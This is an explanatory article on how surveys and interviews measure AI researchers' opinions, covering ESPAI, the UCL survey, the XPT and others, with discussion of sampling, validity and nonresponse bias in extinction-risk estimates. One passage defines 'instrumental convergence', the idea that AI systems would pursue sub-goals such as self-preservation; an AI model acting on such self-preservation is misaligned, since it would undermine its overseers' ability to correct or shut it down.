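# Surveys and Interviews as Measures of Expert Opinion on AI

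## What a measure of expert opinion has to get right

Surveys supply most of the figures on what experts think about artificial intelligence (AI), such as how soon machines might match people at every kind of work or how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. A smaller body of work uses interviews. The best-known survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. News reports tend to quote the results without the question asked or a description of the people who answered, and a reader needs both to decide how much weight to give a figure.

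### What surveys and interviews consist of

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions in the same words and count the answers. They first decide whose opinion they want to describe (the target population), then find a list of such people to invite (the sampling frame) and send out a questionnaire. Most questions are closed: the respondent picks from listed answers or fills in a number. Krosnick (1999) argues in *Survey Research* that if the wording varied from person to person, nobody could tell whether answers differed because of people's opinions or because of how the questions were asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 ESPAI, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave each respondent only a random selection of the questions, so most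 of the published figures are based on fewer people than the headline total.

In a qualitative interview, the researcher talks with one person at a time and can ask what an answer meant. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in March 2022, presented each with the standard arguments that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and asked for their reactions. Someone then has to sort the transcribed answers into categories, a step called coding. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and rewrote the top nine as statements for a survey. Surveys that include open questions also need coding. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the University College London (UCL) survey, which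 included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and coded 3,718 written replies by hand.

The table below also includes a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and skilled forecasters made forecasts and argued over them.

| Study | Fieldwork | People | Who they were | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
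| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | Grace and colleagues |
| Gates interviews | March 2022 | About 100 | AI researchers | Field |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | May–June 2022 | 480 | Researchers on language technology | Michael and colleagues |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Grace and colleagues |
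| XPT | 2022 | 162 | 88 forecasters with strong records, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, 15 in existential risk generally | Grace and colleagues |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | Authors in six AI venues | Grace and colleagues |
| UCL survey | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Authors of AI preprints | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Mostly academic machine-learning researchers | Field |

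O'Donovan and colleagues cite other surveys, which covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2,352 AI scientists (Bao and colleagues), and 1,013 "AI experts" (Pew Research Center). Some studies cover much narrower groups. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists one with 44 replies from about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and another with 75 replies from 135 researchers in AI safety and governance.

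### Why impressions are not enough

Asking around is an unreliable way to learn what researchers think, according to *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), because people mix with others like themselves, and conference panels and social media amplify voices that are already prominent or controversial. The paper's NLP Community Metasurvey, which covered natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), shows how far this can mislead a field about its own views. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty contested statements, then guessed what share of their field would agree. The idea came from the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers, who suspected that a discipline's received wisdom rests on "what most people think most people think".

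Michael and colleagues defined their target population as anyone with at least two papers in the field's main venues over the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this population, or about 5% of it.

The largest gap between respondents' guesses and the field's actual opinion concerned scale. On average, they guessed that 47% of the field would agree that existing techniques, given as much computing power and data as could come to exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. They guessed that 53% would say researchers should make more use of insights from neighbouring sciences such as linguistics, and 82% did. They guessed that 65% would find the field too focused on benchmarks (the standard tests on which researchers compare systems), and 88% did. Their average guess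 was close on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, at 49% compared with an actual 51%. Respondents who called themselves completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, though not by much.

The 47% may reflect ignorance of colleagues' views more than a shared false belief about them. Respondents chose among five bands, each 20 points wide, and random guesses would average 50%. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on impressions of what colleagues think.

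A measure of expert opinion also depends on who responds. Some 58% of the respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. The other 95% of the field did not take part. For agreement with the scaling statement to reach 47% across the whole field, about 49% of these nonrespondents would have had to agree with it, nearly three times the rate among respondents, which is possible but unlikely.

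### Three questions, not one

Suppose someone reports that only 17% of NLP researchers believe in scaling. A reader could doubt that the respondents meant the answers they ticked, that 327 people represent 6,323, or, even granting both, that the other 83% are right. These doubts call for different evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Survey methodologists have standard terms for the first two. *The total survey error framework*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, separates measurement, which is inferring a respondent's attitude from their answer, from representation, which is inferring the population's attitudes from those of the respondents. Doing one well does not make up for doing the other badly. The framework does not cover whether the population's attitude is correct. Michael and colleagues likewise caution that their own results cannot settle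 the issues they asked about by majority vote.

The 2023 ESPAI shows that a survey could measure expert opinion accurately even when that opinion is false. Respondents collectively expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* For the expected gap to hold, AI would have had to be capable of writing a bestseller by about 2006. The opinion would have been false even if all 2,778 respondents had answered carefully and represented their field exactly, which would have made ESPAI a faultless measure of opinion on this point.

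Grace and colleagues write that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth, only one piece of evidence among several. How good that evidence has been can be judged by comparing the predictions with events. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless fault ESPAI for treating researchers as people with privileged access to relevant knowledge, and for asking questions in a way that hides how uncertain and divided they are. The first complaint is about whether researchers can foresee the future, and it could be entirely right even if ESPAI accurately records what they expect. The second, if it holds, is more damaging to a survey of opinion, because it means that the answers do not match what the respondents think.

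### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a method measures what its users say it measures. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when someone repeats it on people whose views have not changed. *Scale Reliability and Validity*, a chapter in the textbook *Social Science Research*, illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale that reads ten pounds light. The scale is reliable because it shows the same number each time the same person steps on it, but it is not valid because that number is wrong.

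The same chapter puts the point as an equation:

$$X = T + E_r + E_s$$

Here *X* is the answer that the researcher records and *T* is the true value. *E_r* is random error, such as the effect of a respondent's mood that day, and *E_s* is systematic error, which pushes all the answers in one direction. Random error spreads the answers out but leaves their average about the same, while systematic error shifts the average, and adding respondents does not correct the shift. The ESPAI forecasts have narrower margins of error in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues caution that this is because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. The narrower margins also do not show that the questions were sound. If the NLP team had repeated their survey a month later through the same Twitter accounts and mailing lists, they would probably have got similar figures, with the same tilt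 towards American Twitter users.

Validity also depends on the claim the answers are used to support. The same ESPAI answers might be a valid measure of what authors at certain conferences expect, a weaker measure of what "AI researchers" expect, and a poor measure of when the predicted events will happen.

Reliability is the easier of the two to check. Researchers can ask the same people the same question twice and compare the answers, but because AI changes so fast, it is hard to tell whether a different answer reflects an error in the measurement or a real change of opinion. For interviews, they can have two people code the same material independently. If the coders put 75 of 100 passages in the same category, their agreement is 0.75.

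### Opinions that people form when asked

So far *T* has stood for an opinion the respondent already holds, but it is often doubtful that they held one before being asked. Krosnick describes four steps in answering a question carefully: working out what it means, searching memory for relevant information, combining that information into a judgement, and fitting the judgement to the available answers. A person can take all four steps without having held the judgement beforehand. In several experiments, respondents gave opinions on obscure or entirely fictitious things.

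The classic evidence comes from political surveys. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in January and June 1980, on topics such as relations with Russia. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Real changes of mind explain little of this, since people switch back and forth between answers in studies with three or more rounds.

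Political scientists disagree about why people's answers shift. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful attitude on such issues and choose an answer almost at random out of politeness. The literature calls these non-attitudes. Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have stable attitudes, but vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman disagree with both, arguing that most people hold a mixture of considerations that pull in different directions, and answer from whichever come to mind first. They cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% in a separate group that was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. It is hard to see why the earlier question would matter so much if people were reporting a fixed attitude or answering at random.

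Long interviews also support their view. They draw on the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who interviewed 28 people about equality and found that, given room to talk, people would "shade, modulate, deny, retract". Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, found something similar in a national telephone survey, where interviewers asked people what came to mind about three policy issues and asked again a month later. Across the two rounds, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides of an issue. This makes it less likely that the doubts Hochschild heard came only from her small sample or from an interviewer pressing people to reflect.

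Adding a "no opinion" box reduces the number of people who give opinions on fictitious things. According to Krosnick, though, it does not make the remaining answers more reliable, and when researchers press the people who ticked the box to answer anyway, their answers are meaningful. Some had ticked it because they were torn or unsure what the question meant, and others just wanted to save effort.

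All these respondents were members of the public answering questions about politics. AI researchers know far more about AI than most voters know about foreign policy, so one would expect steadier answers from them about their own work. But the questions that make headlines are seldom about their own work. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines will become smarter than people, and 10.3% about the social effects. Grace and colleagues reasonably take these low figures as a sign that enthusiasts did not flood the survey, but the figures also suggest that many respondents were working out their answers as they went along. Field asked 111 AI experts about "instrumental convergence", a basic concept in arguments about AI risk. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.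 Of these experts, 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not fit that breakdown.) Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the percentage is rough.

Researchers disagree about what a survey measures when respondents may not have formed an opinion before being asked. If Converse is right about a respondent, that person has no opinion to measure. If Achen is right, the respondent has a fixed opinion, and a clearer question will measure it more accurately. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the survey should measure which way the person leans, and how consistently, across the reasonable ways of asking the question. A single answer is weak evidence of one person's leaning, but an average over hundreds of people can still show how the considerations balance out in a field, as long as the wording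 did not push everyone the same way. On that reading, an ESPAI date for human-level AI is the date that conference authors arrive at when asked for one, and some of them may never have tried to estimate it before.

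## Deciding who counts as an expert

Surveys of AI experts have gone to conference authors, people who post papers online, members of a professional association, people attending a meeting, the most cited authors, or employees of AI companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready-made list of AI researchers when they planned the UCL survey, so they built one. The choice of list matters because people missing from it cannot answer.

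### Where the names come from

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. One peer-reviewed paper was enough to qualify, so a junior co-author counted as much as the head of a laboratory. The list leaves out engineers who build AI systems without writing papers, researchers who had nothing accepted that year, and people who study AI's effects on society and publish elsewhere.

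The choice of leading conferences seems to matter much less. In 2023, ESPAI added four venues to the two conferences it had covered in 2022. Authors from the original and added venues gave dates only about three months apart for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their dates for the automation of every occupation differed by about six years, but those dates were more than ninety years away.

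O'Donovan and colleagues recruited from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They identified 165,226 people who had posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This approach reaches social scientists who study AI, scientists in other fields who apply it, and researchers in companies and the public sector. It also defines AI researchers more loosely, so a biologist who used machine learning for one paper in 2020 could be included. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another fifth said it somewhat did. The questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

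A professional association can use its membership list to decide whom to survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its own community for a study of where AI research is heading. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% came from North America. Members of an association have shown an interest in the field but don't necessarily do research in it, and a membership list omits researchers who never joined.

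O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents in the AAAI survey thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect AGI to arrive eventually by some other route, and the UCL survey left respondents to decide for themselves what AGI means. They therefore don't show that AAAI members are more sceptical than arXiv authors.

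Sometimes a survey's label for its respondents gives little idea of who they are. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the "AI experts" in the Pew Research Center's survey were more optimistic about AI than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. The experts' optimism may come from their knowledge, but people who have built a career on a technology also have other reasons to like it, so the comparison depends heavily on how Pew found its experts.

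Organisers can also pick a panel by hand, as AAAI did when it chose 24 experienced researchers to carry out the study that its members' survey accompanied. A hand-picked panel can include kinds of expertise that publication lists would miss, and it keeps out people with only a passing connection to the field. But organisers tend to choose people they know or whose work they respect, and the panel's average is not an estimate of the average view in any wider population.

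### The same questions put to four groups

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave the same questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, so their results show how much the answers depend on who is asked. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Its members were mostly theorists, and many were critical of large claims about AI. Another group had attended two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, and believed the field should pursue it directly. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

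The survey asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI (median) | Chance of far superior AI within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of an "extremely bad" effect, meaning existential catastrophe (mean) |
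|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of about 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The groups' dates lie within ten years of each other, but people from the conferences put the chance of an existential catastrophe two to four times as high as the Greek researchers and the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account the vast majority of participants at the general AI conferences did technical work. A more likely explanation is that both conference groups had chosen to attend a meeting about the big questions of AI, whereas citation counts and membership of a national association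 don't select for interest in those questions. The groups also disagreed about methods. Of those from the general AI conferences, 46% thought that whole brain emulation, or copying the workings of a brain into a computer, could contribute most to human-level AI, while none of the most cited authors did.

The overall figures depend on how many people replied from each group. The two conference groups made up 115 of the 170 replies, and the overall median of 2040 matches that of the general AI conferences, while every other group's median was 2048 or later. Müller and Bostrom's summary reports that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but the figure was about one in five among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors. Those two groups' figures are rough because each had fewer than 30 people. Still, a survey on the same subject could have drawn less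 than two-thirds of its answers from the conferences.

### How far the list moves an estimate of extinction risk

Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparable, differ far more. The table below starts with ESPAI and the XPT. Hadshar set out the XPT's results on AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. The XPT's superforecasters had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was the speaker.

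| Who answered | When | What they gave the chance of | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors in ESPAI | October 2023 | "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None | 5% |
| 29 AI experts in the XPT | June–October 2022 | AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" | 2100 | 3% |
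| 88 superforecasters in the XPT | June–October 2022 | Same as the AI experts | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" | 2100 | 25% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk | March 2026, before the talk | ESPAI's question, with the added instruction to "assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" | None | In the 40–60% band |

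The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, but most pairs of rows differ in population, wording and date at once. The two XPT groups, however, answered the same question over the same months, and the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The exact ratio is uncertain, because with so few AI experts the 95% confidence interval around their median runs from 0.49% to 10%. Knowledge of AI is also a doubtful explanation for the gap. According to Grace and colleagues, the XPT's specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median of 2%, and its specialists in existential risk generally gave 4.75%. The XPT's divide was thus between people who work on catastrophic risks of any kind and people who forecast as a hobby or for a living.

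ESPAI's 5% and the XPT experts' 3% are close, but they answer different questions, and the differences should push ESPAI's figure up. ESPAI set no deadline, and its question includes futures in which billions of people survive but have permanently lost control. The XPT required that almost everyone die by 2100. Conference authors might have given a figure well below 3% if asked the XPT question. The XPT's results also show how much the definition of the outcome can matter. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the experts' median was 12% instead of 3%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13% instead of 0.38%.

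The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so their 25% also covers other causes such as nuclear war and pandemics, though AI is presumably most of it. It also covers disempowerment, which some of them thought much more likely than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Even so, the choice of respondents must account for much of the gap with ESPAI. None of the 59 safety leaders answered below 5%, while 42% of ESPAI respondents gave less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Differences in wording and two years of AI progress could have raised everyone's answers, but they are unlikely to have removed all the low ones from a cross-section of the field.

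The Harvard audience was not an expert group, since only 10 of the 89 rated their prior knowledge of the arguments as expert level. Kestin and Soares give several reasons for caution in comparing it with ESPAI: the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an extra clause, people picked from seven bands where ESPAI let them type any number, and the two surveys were more than two years apart. One of their findings suggests that choosing to attend mattered more than knowledge. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who had read little. After an hour of talk and discussion, the median answer moved up to the 60–80% band.

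The effect of the date is the hardest to judge. In ESPAI, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but this is little help in guessing what conference authors would have said in 2026. To separate the three influences, someone would have to send the same question to all these groups in the same month, much as Müller and Bostrom did with their four groups.

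### What AI researchers are experts in

Even if a survey had a complete list of AI researchers, they might not be the right people to ask. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Training a better model takes different skills from judging how governments, markets and armies will respond to it, and studies in other fields have found that subject experts often forecast poorly.

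Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, which puts them among the best placed to make an educated guess. The stronger claim sometimes made, that nobody is better placed, depends on how they compare with the alternatives, most obviously people with a proven forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared XPT participants' forecasts with events on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, which gives no reason to let either group's forecasts override the other's. The questions covered several subjects besides AI, and Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical fields or to the distant future.

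The case against relying on AI researchers is stronger for questions about social effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy specialists, superforecasters and the public to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This made it possible to separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its consequences. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. If that holds for other social effects, AI researchers' expertise is mainly in the pace of AI progress, which accounts for less of the disagreement.

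The same study suggests that the choice of experts matters less for some questions than for others. Differences between groups were small compared with the differences within them. The median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters, and 5.3% among AI company staff and policy specialists taken together. Those gaps would matter for public finances, but they are much smaller than the eightfold gap between the XPT's groups on extinction.

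One could instead survey people who have studied the risks of AI. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking longer presumably improves a forecast, but people may also think about a danger because they already worry about it, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result. This problem is worse for the safety leaders, since someone who concludes that the risk is negligible is unlikely to make a career of reducing it. A survey of risk specialists therefore cannot show whether they are worried because they know more. However, a survey of conference authors includes many people who have barely considered the risks. Reporting the two groups' answers separately is more informative than presenting only one group's answers as expert opinion.

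### Company researchers who no longer publish

Publication lists miss some of the people who know the most advanced systems best. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because company researchers use it, yet more than 75% of their respondents worked in universities. They warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, commercial secrecy could make it harder to learn what researchers think.

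Company researchers who publish are an imperfect stand-in for those who don't. In ESPAI, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as academics', and they were slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes. In the UCL survey, they were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of the rest. These differences are modest, but interviewers have found sharper ones. Company researchers on ESPAI's list were also less likely to reply. A survey team can partly correct for this by giving more weight to those who did, but weighting can't recover the views of people who were never on the list.

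It is unclear which way the absence of researchers who work with unreleased models biases the results. These researchers may expect faster progress because they have seen more of it. They also have money and reputation at stake, which could make them play down the dangers, but some joined a company because the dangers worried them.

The direct remedy is to build the list of experts from companies. Karger and colleagues identified the organisations behind the leading AI models, along with well-funded start-ups, and picked research and engineering staff from them at random. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and they paid experts $100 an hour. Their final sample included 27 people from the industry, and most of the analyses combine them with 25 policy specialists. The researchers caution that the results for these groups describe the people they recruited, not AI company staff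 in general.

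## Finding out whether those who did not answer think differently

Most of the people on a survey's list never answer. In the 2023 ESPAI about 85% did not, and in the UCL survey more than 90%. If the silent majority think much like the people who replied, their absence does little harm. If they think differently, the results describe only the kind of researcher who fills in questionnaires about AI. (Interviewers face the same problem when people turn them down.)

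### Counting the answers

A survey team has some choice in how it calculates both the numerator and the denominator of a response rate. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the rulebook of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives six formulas and calls it unacceptable to report only that "the response rate is X". The formulas differ in whether they count partly completed questionnaires as responses and in how they treat people who may or may not belong to the target population.

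The published response rates are 15% for ESPAI and 7.6% for the UCL survey. The table shows the counts behind them and gives each percentage as a share of all emails sent.

| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Answers the team used | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

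Grace and colleagues calculated a response rate of 15% by excluding 1,607 emails that bounced and dividing the number of people who answered any question (2,778) by the number of remaining emails (18,459). AAPOR treats an undelivered email as a case of unknown eligibility, because the person may have changed address. An author who has moved to another university is still eligible, so a more cautious calculation keeps the bounced emails in the denominator, which gives 13.8%.

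The UCL survey's 7.6% response rate matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. O'Donovan and colleagues cite AAPOR's sixth formula, the most generous, which counts partial questionnaires. But AAPOR classes people who leave early as refusals, so 7.6% is right only if all 2,277 people who started but did not finish got far enough to count as partial answers. The analysis used only finished questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260.

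Comparisons between surveys' response rates can vary widely depending on how each rate is calculated. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies to its critics by comparing its 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey. The 15% counts everyone who answered anything, as a share of working addresses, while the 4% counts only the responses left after exclusions, as a share of all addresses. This makes ESPAI's rate nearly four times the UCL survey's, whereas the published figures make it twice as high. Counting people who finished, as a share of all emails sent, gives 13.2% for ESPAI and 5.3% for the UCL survey, a ratio of about two and a half.

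Neither response rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the predicted rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This is some evidence against careless fieldwork, but a normal response rate can still leave room for a large error.

### How much error a low rate allows

Suppose each person on the list has some probability *p* of answering, and an opinion *y*, which is 1 if they hold a certain view and 0 if they don't. People with a high *p* turn up among the respondents more often, so their opinions count for more in the average. The resulting error is approximately

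$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,\,y)}{\bar{p}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between willingness to answer and opinion, which is positive if people who hold the view are more willing to answer. The denominator is the average probability of answering, which in practice is the response rate. If willingness is unrelated to opinion, the numerator and the bias are both zero, however few people answer.

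Suppose half the members of a field are worried about AI, and 18% of the worried and 12% of the others answer a survey. The response rate is 15%, and the covariance between answering and being worried is 0.015. The bias is therefore 0.015 / 0.15, or ten percentage points, so 60% of respondents are worried. If offering money raises both rates by 45 points, to 63% and 57%, the bias falls to 2.5 points. If it instead quadruples both rates, to 72% and 48%, the overall response rate is again 60%, but the bias is still ten points. A higher response rate reduces the bias only if the rate among the less responsive group grows by a larger factor than the rate among the other group.

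Without assumptions about the people who did not answer, we can learn very little about the whole group from a survey with a 15% response rate. Of the ESPAI respondents who were asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% gave a chance above 10%. (The paper's abstract gives the threshold as "at least a 10% chance", which would also include answers of exactly 10%, and many people answer in round numbers.) These respondents are 47% of 15%, or about 7% of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 85% agreed with them, to 92%, if all of them did.

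It is more useful to ask how much response rates must have differed to produce a given error, since nobody believes either extreme. For the true share to be 30%, people who saw a risk above 10% would have to have answered at about twice the rate of everyone else, and for it to be 20%, at three and a half times the rate. A twofold difference is conceivable for a survey with a reputation, but the larger one would require one group to have been very strongly drawn to answer.

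The statistician Xiao-Li Meng offers another way to express the problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, warned of a paradox in large datasets: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His measure is the correlation, ρ, between whether a person answered and what that person thinks. If *f* is the fraction of the population that answered and σ is the spread of opinion in the population, the error of the survey's average is

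$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

From this he derived an effective sample size, the number of people in a true random sample, all of whom answer, that would do equally well. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives it as roughly *f* / (1 − *f*) divided by ρ². For ESPAI, *f* is 2,778 / 18,459, or 0.1505. If ρ were 0.05,

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{0.1505}{0.8495} \times \frac{1}{0.05^2} \approx 71$$

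So 2,778 answers would be as precise as about 71. According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), the formula strictly gives an upper limit on the effective sample size. The paper applied it to a poll on the 2024 American presidential election and found that effective samples shrank by more than 99% in the biggest states.

A correlation of 0.05 is about seven times what a true random sample of ESPAI's list would typically produce. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the correlation in such a sample is typically around one divided by the square root of the population, which is about 0.007 for this list. Still, a little self-selection is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. If opinion in the field were evenly split, it would mean that about 17% of one side answered and 13% of the other.

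The figure of 71 is also less damning than it sounds, because for a view that about half the field holds, it corresponds to an error of about six percentage points. A true share of 41% instead of 47% would hardly change anyone's conclusions from ESPAI. The calculation does undermine the tiny margin of error that a sample of thousands appears to justify. At the same correlation, the UCL survey's 4,260 answers would be equivalent to a random sample of only about 18. But because the survey's response rate was so low, it would take stronger self-selection to reach a correlation of 0.05, with roughly 5.3% of one side answering and 3.3% of the other.

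The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, because calculating ρ requires knowing the true figure for the whole population. Outside opinion research, that figure is sometimes available. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two huge surveys with official records of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey drew about 250,000 answers a week and the other about 75,000, and the estimates from both were far too high. There is no official record of AI researchers' opinions. A reply to that study, *Big data, big problems* (2021), argues that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose, and that a survey whose estimates are biased may still track changes over time. If the same sorts of people answered ESPAI in 2022 and 2023, the change between the two years could be more trustworthy than either year's figure.

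### The charge of self-selection

Critics gave reasons to expect that experts' views on AI were correlated with whether they answered ESPAI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several pointed to its funders, including Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both back effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, complained that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything.

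Objections to wording mostly concern what the answers mean, but here they also affected who answered. Dietterich was invited, read the questions and declined. His opinion led him not to answer, which is the mechanism in the bias formula. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had similar objections but took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard".

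Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to answer. Those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect on the answers, which is fair for citations but slightly understates the difference by experience. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. The figure was 59.0% among those with over 1,000 citations, but 51.4% among people with ten or more years in their field and 48.0% among those with twenty or more.

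In *Scientific American*, Grace replied to the concern about funders by saying that she had written about the arguments against AI causing extinction and that her colleagues' beliefs vary. The *FAQ* adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. A motive is also not evidence of bias. Funding can affect who answers only if invitees know about it, or at least recognise the people who sent the email.

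### What ESPAI's checks can and cannot rule out

The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so someone who knew nothing about the survey could hardly have decided whether to take part because of its questions about extinction. But the emails named some of the researchers and their affiliations, and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, which had been widely publicized. Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and says a few of them wrote to make sure interested colleagues had been invited.

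Her rough upper limit on their number is the 10.3% of respondents who had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, a group that presumably includes almost everyone working on AI safety. Even if all of them put the risk above 10%, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 47% to 41%. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the result came from a large number of activists answering the survey.

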